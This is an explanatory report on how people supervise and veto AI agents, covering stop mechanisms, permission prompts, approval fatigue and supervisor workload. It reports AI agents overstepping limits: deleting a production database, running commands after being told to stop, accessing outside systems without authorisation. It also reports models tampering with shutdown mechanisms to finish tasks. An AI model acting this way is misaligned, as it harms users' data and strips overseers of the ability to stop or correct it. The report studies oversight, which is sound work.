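| Understanding | After the deletion | About a minute, from her question to her first order |
| Decision | After the deletion | By 6.01 |
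| Action | Crane contacted Railway within 10 minutes | Orders by phone from 6.01 to 6.03, then a run to the computer |
| Stopping | Impossible once Railway had the request | After 6.03, when she killed the processes |

At PocketOS the available time was too short for almost anyone to stop the agent. Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do within about a minute, then spent at least as long again trying to stop the agent. Her emails were disappearing in batches, so a control that worked at 6.01 would have saved the ones she lost after that.

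OpenClaw already aborted a run if the user sent certain phrases, and within days its developers published a test version that added many more, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue's messages of 6.01 and 6.03 would now work, but "Stop don't do anything" might not, because the phrase still has to be the whole message. A stop button on the phone would avoid this problem, and a person in a panic shouldn't have to guess the right words.

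### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

A stop should act on the program that runs the agent's commands, or on the systems that receive them, rather than depend on the model to read and obey a message. Crane came to a similar view because the agent's written instructions already included safety rules. Crane also describes a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" to Cursor's agent, which acknowledged the order and then ran more commands.

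In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how often agents obey such orders. Each agent had to check the health of a server, a harmless job that took several commands. After the first or second command, it received an order to halt, run nothing more and report back. The order came at the end of a command's output in some trials and as a message in the conversation in others.

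OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of 40 trials. After the order to stop, they ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. Their final reports never mentioned the order when it came in a command's output, but all 20 did when it came in the conversation, where it was more visible. Even then, the agents finished the work before mentioning it.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better in a later round that put the order in the output. Munirathinam also tested how agents responded when a server told them to withdraw before they had started.

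| Model | Withdrew before starting | Stopped partway through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

GPT-4o-mini always withdrew at the start but never stopped midway, so a test of one behavior doesn't predict the other. An operator would have to measure both for each model.

An agent may have good reason to ignore an order to stop that appears in a command's output, because attackers can plant instructions there and an agent that obeyed all of them would be easy to sabotage. That doesn't explain the 20 trials in which the order came through the conversation. The job was harmless to finish, though, and agents might behave differently if the next command would delete something.

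Munirathinam then had the surrounding program scan every tool result for the order and end the run as soon as it found one. This stopped the agent in all 120 trials across six models and never ended a run by mistake in 60 trials without an order. When the program left stopping to the models, they stopped in only 28 of 120 trials, 20 of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other five models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the six) each stopped in at most 5 of their 20 trials.

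A mechanism that the model can't influence should get a perfect score, so the 120 trials mainly confirm that the program had no bugs. The mechanism also works only on commands that the program hasn't sent yet, so it could not have recalled the request that deleted PocketOS's database.

The stop mechanism must also be out of the agent's reach. Munirathinam cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues (2025), who warned models in the middle of a task that their computer environment was about to shut down. Over more than 100,000 trials, several models interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so up to 97 per cent of the time, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. An agent that can edit files and end processes may be able to disable a kill switch that runs on the same machine.

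### Corrections partway through a task

Users often want to redirect an agent without stopping it. Zou, Miao and colleagues tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), using 165 tasks on websites such as online shops, maps and forums. They interrupted each agent about 60 per cent of the way through a task with a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest kettle in a shop and then add that it has to be red.

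When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 per cent of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 about 23 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a Qwen3 model fell in between. Most successes came within about ten actions of the interruption, counting the actions needed to finish the task.

These figures understate how well the agents took in the message, because many of the tasks were hard even without an interruption. Opus met the final requirements in 91 of the 165 tasks when it received the extra message and in 22 when it did not, so it clearly used the correction in many cases. But the test does not show whether an agent would drop a harmful plan before its next action, as a veto requires.

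Interrupting a model with new information while it reasons can make its answers less accurate. Wu and colleagues tested this on several open models, including Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, as they worked on mathematics and programming problems. When the information arrived late in the reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent. In most of the resulting errors, the models failed to accept the update and work it into their answer. Adding a short prompt to guide the models in handling the update solved this on the easier mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder ones.

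Wu and colleagues also tried cutting the reasoning short by inserting a marker that closes it. When the marker came early, the models often went on reasoning inside their answers, which grew up to ten times as long. The marker is only more text for the model to read, so the model may keep reasoning after it. The program can be sure of ending the reasoning only by stopping the model from generating any more text. The experiment used single questions and no tools, so it is only indirect evidence about agents.

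### How often people interrupt

Outside experiments, the best figures on interruptions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions in late 2025 and early 2026. Part of the data came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The study timed each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

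The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but in October 2025 one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. That length then fell slightly, perhaps because many new users had joined. Someone who watches an agent for 45 minutes has been watching longer than it took Mackworth's volunteers to start missing more of the clock's jumps.

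People who had used the agent for around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. Experienced users also let the agent run without asking for approval in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 per cent for newer users. They seem to move from approving actions in advance (management by consent) towards intervening only when needed (management by exception). Anthropic interprets the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

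Few of these interruptions look like emergency stops. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not measure whether interruptions meant to prevent harm came in time.

Most actions can still be corrected after the agent takes them. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one. But they probably cluster in certain jobs, so many agents would take none and some would take many.

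The 0.8 per cent is a rough estimate because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could not always tell a real action from a test. Reversibility can also be hard to judge from one call. After the PocketOS deletion, nobody could tell Crane for more than a day whether Railway could recover the data.

### Detection times at OpenAI and Anthropic

Yue was watching her agent, but companies run many agents that nobody watches. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. Detecting this access took far longer than any of the vetoes described so far.

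Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April. The company began reviewing its records on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day and had identified three incidents by the next. The shutdown took less than a day once staff were looking, but the earliest incidents had gone unnoticed for 12 weeks or more. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Rigsby's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that the review also missed a case from January, which the company found only later. That case went undetected for about six months or more.

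OpenAI gives more exact dates for its own incident. The activity began on 8 July, and the agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July and reached initial containment on 20 July. It had about three days from 8 July to prevent the break-in but took twelve to reach initial containment, so its time margin was roughly minus nine days.

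Staff had an earlier chance to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. They faced much the same double bind as the air traffic controllers, who had to justify stepping in before the evidence was strong.

OpenAI has since set itself time limits. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Another agent reached the internet on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this five days later and paused training again. Detection therefore took at most five days.

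A response within an hour would have been soon enough to prevent July's break-in, which came three days after the first activity, but the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. European trading firms, whose programs can lose money every second, must produce an alert within five seconds.

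## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

Many AI agents run in a program that displays a permission prompt, a request to approve one action, and holds the action until the user answers. The user can take as long as they like, whereas at PocketOS there were nine seconds at most. In a test with more than a thousand people, participants caught about one in seven harmful actions at a permission prompt. They would have caught nearly all of them if lack of time were the only reason people fail to veto harmful actions.

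### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that their answers to the prompts were what mattered.

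143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command. An automatic reviewer, a program that uses an AI model to approve or block actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both, the testers would have added only six blocked commands to the reviewer's 937.

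Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time. Among those who saw it after 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5 per cent, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles the one Mackworth found in people watching a clock, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who approved everything quickly may have got through more prompts, which would mean the late group contained more careless people from the start.

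Anthropic ran the study while deciding whether to make the automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were paid to work in a test environment, which gave them less reason to read a command than developers whose own databases are at risk, though being evaluated might have made the testers more careful than usual. Nobody has repeated the test with developers working on their own code, so 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how often those developers would catch such a command. Even so, the setting alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

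The reviewer's score also depends on which commands it is tested on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the reviewer missed 17 per cent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Rejecting plans and approving commands

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That is weak evidence that they are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 200 should be refused, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.5 per cent.

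The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is 13 times the rate for single commands. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of veto. But the rejected plans show that users will take the trouble to say no. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what they wanted.

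By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had either switched approval prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

Evidence about harm in real projects is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic reviewer. But the reviewer was optional then, and people may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also exclude sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

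In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), developers described their habits in 18 interviews and a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought that reading everything would defeat the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported, and the share who read carefully is probably lower.

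### A game with a threat every few seconds

scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* introduced a browser game in which players have 60 seconds to approve or deny a series of commands from an AI agent. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, or about ten decisions a run and six seconds each. The average player missed about a third of the threats.

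| Kind of threat | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the computer | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Contacting an unknown address | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project | Reading the password file for a cloud account | 35.0% |

Players with six seconds per command did far better than the paid testers, who had no such countdown. The groups saw different commands, and people who choose to play a security game probably know more about security than most people. The bigger difference is that the game warned players about threats, and about 34 per cent of its commands were threats, while each tester saw one threat in a whole session.

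The rarer dangerous commands are, the larger the share of a supervisor's refusals that are mistaken. Suppose she blocks two-thirds of dangerous commands and, by mistake, a fifth of safe ones. If 340 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, as in the game, she blocks about 227 dangerous and 132 safe commands, so 63 per cent of her refusals are correct. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, she blocks about 200 safe commands and has a two-thirds chance of stopping the dangerous one, so roughly one refusal in 300 is correct. Few people would keep refusing so often when almost every refusal is wrong, and once they approve more commands to get their work done, they also miss more of the dangerous ones.

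Even in the game, suspicion led players to block safe commands. They blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45 per cent of the time. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Misses rose towards the end of each run. Players may have been tired, but after less than a minute they could equally have been hurrying to fit in a few more commands.

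### Commands that don't show what they do

Players most often missed the command "npm run analyze", which 65 per cent approved. It tells npm, a common programming tool, to run whatever script the project's settings list under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. Players could have read the script in the agent's log, just above the prompt.

The game had three commands of this type, and players missed 52.5 per cent of them, compared with 28.4 per cent of other attacks that sent data out or ran unknown code. A familiar name therefore nearly doubled the miss rate, even though the evidence was on screen. In real work, the evidence may be in a file the agent edited an hour earlier.

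Approval prompts in existing products often give people little help in judging an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed these prompts and found that most show a raw command on a single line. Products also offer fuller views, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, but mainly for file edits and plans.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 partly to problems with user review. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. Some cases involved both problems. Because people file reports only after damage, the counts don't show how often prompts prevented it. They suggest that turning prompts off contributes to more accidents than misreading them, although some users presumably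 turned them off because they couldn't understand them.

More supervision can also cause people to overlook things. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. The agents avoided more of these traps when a person was watching, but the watchers' attention narrowed and their mental workload grew.

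### Checking code without a deadline

Approving a command takes seconds, so it leaves little trace of what the person was thinking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a longer kind of check. They gave each of 36 people who knew Python six short tasks and a coding agent to do them. Smart glasses recorded where the participants looked, and the computer logged what they typed and ran.

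The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two it failed the automatic checks, with a comment pointing out the fault. In the other two it had a silent defect, a fault that the checks didn't catch. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, and they could test the code for as long as they wanted before handing it in.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed it.

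| How far the checking got | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without such a test. The largest drop-off was between checking the work at all and checking something relevant. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its work might not reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

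Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code after they found the defect, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped them catch the defects they missed. Nobody was hurrying them, and they stopped because they thought they had finished.

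A recent failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When there was one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it only hints that a single success can restore trust. There is better evidence for the increase in alertness. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51 per cent in the second half, after seeing how their first three solutions had really done. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

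Neither gaze nor heart rate reliably distinguished the tasks where people caught the defect from those where they missed it. Eye tracking would therefore give a program little evidence of whether a user was paying attention when approving an action. The tasks were short, the defects were artificial, and the success rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so the overall rate of 39 per cent is weak evidence of how often people would catch defects in other code.

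### Rules that users write in advance

If people approve too much when a prompt interrupts them, they might do better by deciding beforehand what to allow. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages and buying a lounge pass.

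One group approved every action. In another, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the rest to the user. In the last group, users first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Other kinds of action ran automatically.

| | Approve everything | Model filters first | Own rules |
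|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, including setting rules |

People with their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved each action individually (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32). Yan later added people to the rules group without random assignment, but the gap was similar among those assigned at random.

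The rules had little effect because users set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which put the decision off until the prompt appeared. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 at a prompt. The experiment doesn't show why these users approved more than the other groups did. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that the limits were already in place.

Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful either. Those who saw 10 prompts blocked slightly less than those who saw 18, although a day of 18 prompts may be too short to cause fatigue. The group that approved everything had no countdown and spent about eight seconds on each prompt, only two seconds more than the game allowed.

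These people had no software background, yet they stopped 60 per cent of the unrequested actions, while the professional testers stopped 14 per cent of the dangerous commands. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, and more than a third of the actions warranted questioning. Either difference could explain the better result. The unrequested actions were also milder than the dangerous commands. For example, most people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many would welcome.

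### How often an agent should ask

Designers can also have agents ask for approval less often and at better moments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the timing of these checks as a scheduling problem. They watched eight people use agents for jobs such as travel booking and repeatedly saw the same sequence. The user checks whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, the user goes back through the steps to find the first error and tells the agent how to correct it, and the agent redoes everything from that step on.

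Their model finds the checkpoints that minimise the expected time. Suppose the user last verified step i, and the next check comes after step j:

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) · V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) · [(m − i) · d + f + (j − m + 1) · r + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. Here c is the time for a check, d the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, f the time to explain the correction and r the time to redo one step. V(k) is the shortest expected time from a verified step k to the end. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of no error is p^(j − i). A computer works backwards from the last step and picks the j with the lowest T for each i. All of these quantities except V can differ from step to step.

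A shopping task in the experiment had eight steps, each taking 20 seconds to redo. If the first step is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo all eight, which takes 160 seconds. If the user also checks after the fourth step, the agent redoes only four and saves 80 seconds. If the last step is wrong, the check after the fourth step saves almost no time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people with simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. Each person did every kind of task both with checks along the way and with one check at the end. Checking along the way cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or by 13.5 per cent. It saved about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when the error came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when the error came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred checking along the way.

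The gain from extra checks depends on the agent being unreliable. The researchers assumed an 87.5 per cent success rate for each shopping step, so the agent gets all eight steps right only about a third of the time. If the rate were 99.9 per cent, it would get all eight right more than 99 times in 100, and extra checks would mostly waste time. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look closely.

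The model also assumes that a user who checks a step will judge it correctly, which Dissanayake's programmers often failed to do. The only loss it counts is time. However well the checks were spaced, one that came after the PocketOS deletion would have been too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy, and the check has to come before any irreversible action.

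### Habit, missing context and time pressure

Time pressure explains the least. Most of the paid testers approved the dangerous command even though there was no countdown, and the programmers handed in faulty code when they could have kept testing. People do put pressure on themselves, because the agent does nothing while they read. But a longer time limit on a permission prompt wouldn't relieve that pressure.

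Habit includes at least fatigue within a session and the expectation, learned from hundreds of harmless prompts, that the next one will be harmless too. Fatigue seems to matter less. If all 1,053 testers had blocked the command at the early rate of 17 per cent, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, reducing misses by only 4 per cent. Fatigue could matter more for somebody who answers prompts all day. The expectation of harmless prompts probably has the larger effect. Players who expected threats and had six seconds for each command missed only 12 per cent of the obviously destructive ones, while the testers missed 86 per cent of commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

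Missing context matters most when the command doesn't show the danger. Even a suspicious supervisor can then miss it, as happened with "npm run analyze", and needs a better description of the action rather than more attention. Missing context explains less of the 1,053 testers' behavior if their commands were as plainly dangerous as Anthropic judged them to be.

No experiment has varied all these causes separately, so this ranking is based on comparing studies that used different people and different commands. A better test would show similar people the same dangerous commands while varying how rare the commands were, how well the prompt explained them and how long people had to answer.

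## One supervisor for many machines

A person who supervises one AI agent can answer its permission prompt as soon as it appears. If she supervises a dozen, the prompt may wait while she deals with another agent, so a decision that takes ten seconds can arrive two minutes late. This wait lengthens the alert stage of the veto.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers studied the problem first, because they wanted one person to run several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out:

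fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to set it right. If each robot can run alone for eight minutes and then needs 80 seconds of help, the operator can help six others while one runs alone, so the fan-out, or the number of robots one person can handle, is seven.

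The two times are not independent. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot instructed in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator gains nothing. Interaction time also grows as the operator adds robots, because she has to remember what each one was doing. Much of that time is spent thinking, which nobody can time directly, so in *Fan-out* Olsen and Wood measured the fan-out and the robots' active time and calculated the interaction effort from those.

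*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of fan-out for AI agents. Twenty people did 400 tasks on websites with an agent that they could pause or take over from. On the standard tasks, the agent worked for 93.1 seconds on average and the person for 23.9, which gives a fan-out of about 4.9. On tasks that people chose themselves, it is about 6.2.

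Both figures are probably too high, because the human time seems to include only the steps people took, not the time they spent watching. Some users also rarely intervened, which raises the calculated fan-out whether the agent needed no help or the user missed its mistakes.

### Problems nobody has noticed

The original formula assumes that the operator attends to each robot the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting:

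fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. If the robot in the earlier example waits 80 seconds on average before anyone attends to it, the fan-out drops from seven to four.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, each supervising four simulated military drones. On average, an operator took 81.5 seconds to deal with a drone, and a drone waited 35 seconds in the queue. When the operator had not noticed a problem, the wait averaged 263.7 seconds. In the busier sessions, including the waits cut the estimated fan-out (the number of drones one person can supervise) by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the computer helped.

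The cut was smallest under management by exception, where the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators had less to do but still overlooked drones that needed a new route. Another version warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and the queues grew.

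Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the unnoticed delays were large enough to suggest that capacity estimates based on interaction times alone may be unreliable. Neglect time may also be the wrong starting point. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different model and reports that it is more accurate than the usual models based on neglect time.

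### Eight, twelve and sixteen missiles

In an experiment with simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles, each operator supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Cummings describes the job as following the missiles on a map and redirecting them in flight when the situation changed. New targets appeared every two or four minutes. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that, at both rates, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. The limit for this task is therefore somewhere above 12, but the experiment did not test 13, 14 or 15.

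Cummings and Mitchell cite this experiment among several in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Their own drone experiment did not test that threshold, which is best treated as a rule of thumb, because one long job that fills 70 per cent of an hour is different from forty short jobs that fill the same time.

The number of machines one person can supervise also depends on which decisions are left to the operator. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared earlier experiments and found limits from 1 to 12 vehicles. Operators who approved the computer's plans and had some help with navigation could manage four or five. Limits reached 8 to 12 only with more automation, which the review associates with management by exception.

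However, the paper's own table classes the missile operators' decisions about the mission as management by consent. They could handle 12 missiles because the missiles did all their own navigation. Designers may therefore be able to increase the number of machines one person can supervise by automating routine work while still requiring approval for the most important decisions. But operators in one of the drone experiments got used to approving proposals that were usually correct, and destroyed more things that were not targets.

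A person can supervise only a limited number of machines, even when the job is just to watch. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles without having to control them. IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* quotes the researchers' conclusion that five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the supervisor.

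### A queue of queries

Fan-out is the number of machines a person can keep working, but the effectiveness of a veto depends on how soon she answers. Suppose each AI agent raises a query every ten minutes on average, and a supervisor needs 30 seconds on average to review one. She could supervise 21 agents according to the fan-out formula.

To work out the delays, suppose also that queries arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. She answers queries in the order they arrive. Then:

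mean time to an answer = mean review time / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the supervisor's time spent on reviews. Twelve agents raise 12 queries every ten minutes. At 30 seconds each, the reviews take six minutes in total, so u is 0.6 and the mean time to an answer is 30 / (1 − 0.6) = 75 seconds. The share of queries still unanswered after t seconds is e^(−t / mean time to an answer).

| Agents | Share of her time | Mean time to an answer | Not answered within 60 s |
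|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 1.25 min | 45% |
| 14 | 70% | 1.7 min | 55% |
| 16 | 80% | 2.5 min | 67% |
| 19 | 95% | 10 min | 90% |

With 20 agents, reviews would fill all the supervisor's time and the queue would keep growing. If each query needs an answer within 60 seconds, almost half her answers would come too late even with 12 agents, although she would be free for 40 per cent of the time. To answer at least four in five queries within a minute, she could supervise only three agents.

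With 12 agents, adding a second supervisor to the same queue would cut the share of late answers from 45 to 16 per cent. Halving the average review time would cut it to about 6 per cent, because this also shortens reviews that take more than a minute even without a wait in the queue. A clearer description of each action could therefore reduce late answers more than a second supervisor would, provided that supervisors don't save time by reading less.

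The figures in the table are for agents that keep working and raising new queries while they wait, as they do under management by exception. Under management by consent, each agent stops until it gets an answer, so it can't add to the queue. The mean time to an answer for 19 agents then falls from 10 minutes to about 1.7 minutes, and the agents spend about 15 per cent of their time waiting or under review. An overloaded supervisor mostly delays the work under management by consent, but under management by exception she misses her chance to object.

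The model also leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Priorities.** If one query in ten is urgent and goes to the front of the queue, the mean time to an answer for urgent queries from 12 agents falls from 75 to about 49 seconds, while the others wait only about three seconds longer. But something has to recognise which queries are urgent.
- **Switching costs.** A supervisor who turns to a different agent has to recall what it was doing. If that adds 15 seconds to each review, 12 agents take up 90 per cent of her time and the mean time to an answer rises to 7.5 minutes.
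- **Bursts.** Agents that use the same service may all get stuck when it fails. If 12 of them ask at once, the last gets an answer after six minutes on average.
- **Fatigue.** The model's supervisor works at the same speed and with the same care all day.

Priorities can help, but the other three make the real delays longer or the answers worse. More basically, this queue leaves out any problem that an agent doesn't raise. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did not ask anyone, so a supervisor with an empty queue would have been no more able to stop it than a busy one.

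### Why people turn away

Somebody has to be watching to catch a mistake that an agent doesn't flag. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched for errors, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But the interviewees mostly found the agent's running record of its reasoning hard to follow, and watching often felt like wasted time. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media.

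They couldn't plan around the waits either, because a task might take "within five seconds, or like an hour". Someone who knew an agent needed four minutes could start a four-minute job. Without that knowledge, people either stayed and felt idle or left and had to keep checking.

Pu and colleagues then observed 16 people using agents to make short videos or build small web tools. The median wait was 76 seconds, somewhat longer than the median turn in Claude Code. Participants left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits and spent 35 per cent of the waiting time on other tabs. They answered messages, shopped and looked at lunch menus. They left more often when making videos, where the screen showed little except a spinner.

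Most agents need nothing most of the time, so it is reasonable to turn away during any single wait. Being able to turn away also makes running several agents at once attractive, which four of the participants said they did. But an agent may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment, so people who turn away still have to keep part of their attention on it, which one participant described as "your vigilance is everywhere".

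The researchers also tested a side panel called Sidecar, which picked out decisions the agent had made without instructions and suggested ideas to explore. With the panel, people left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits and spent 13 per cent of the time on other tabs. Six of them noticed unwanted decisions early enough to redirect the agent while it was still working.

With the panel, the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Many people also looked at the panel instead of the code, much as the drone operators had concentrated on their schedule. Participants had only one assigned task at a time, in a session of about an hour. Somebody with 12 agents and 12 panels would have much more to read, and the experiment can't show whether the panels would still help.

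### Ten thousand agents at once

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*). The problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and that formal verification, in which a computer checks each step of a proof, took another 17 hours.

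One person looking at each of those agents once, for 30 seconds, would have needed 83 hours. If the agents had raised queries as often as those in the queue example, they would have raised 1,000 a minute. Answering them would have kept 500 people busy without a break, or required more than 700 people if each was to be busy less than 70 per cent of the time. At this scale people can check only a sample of the agents' work, or rely on summaries and alarms that other programs produce.

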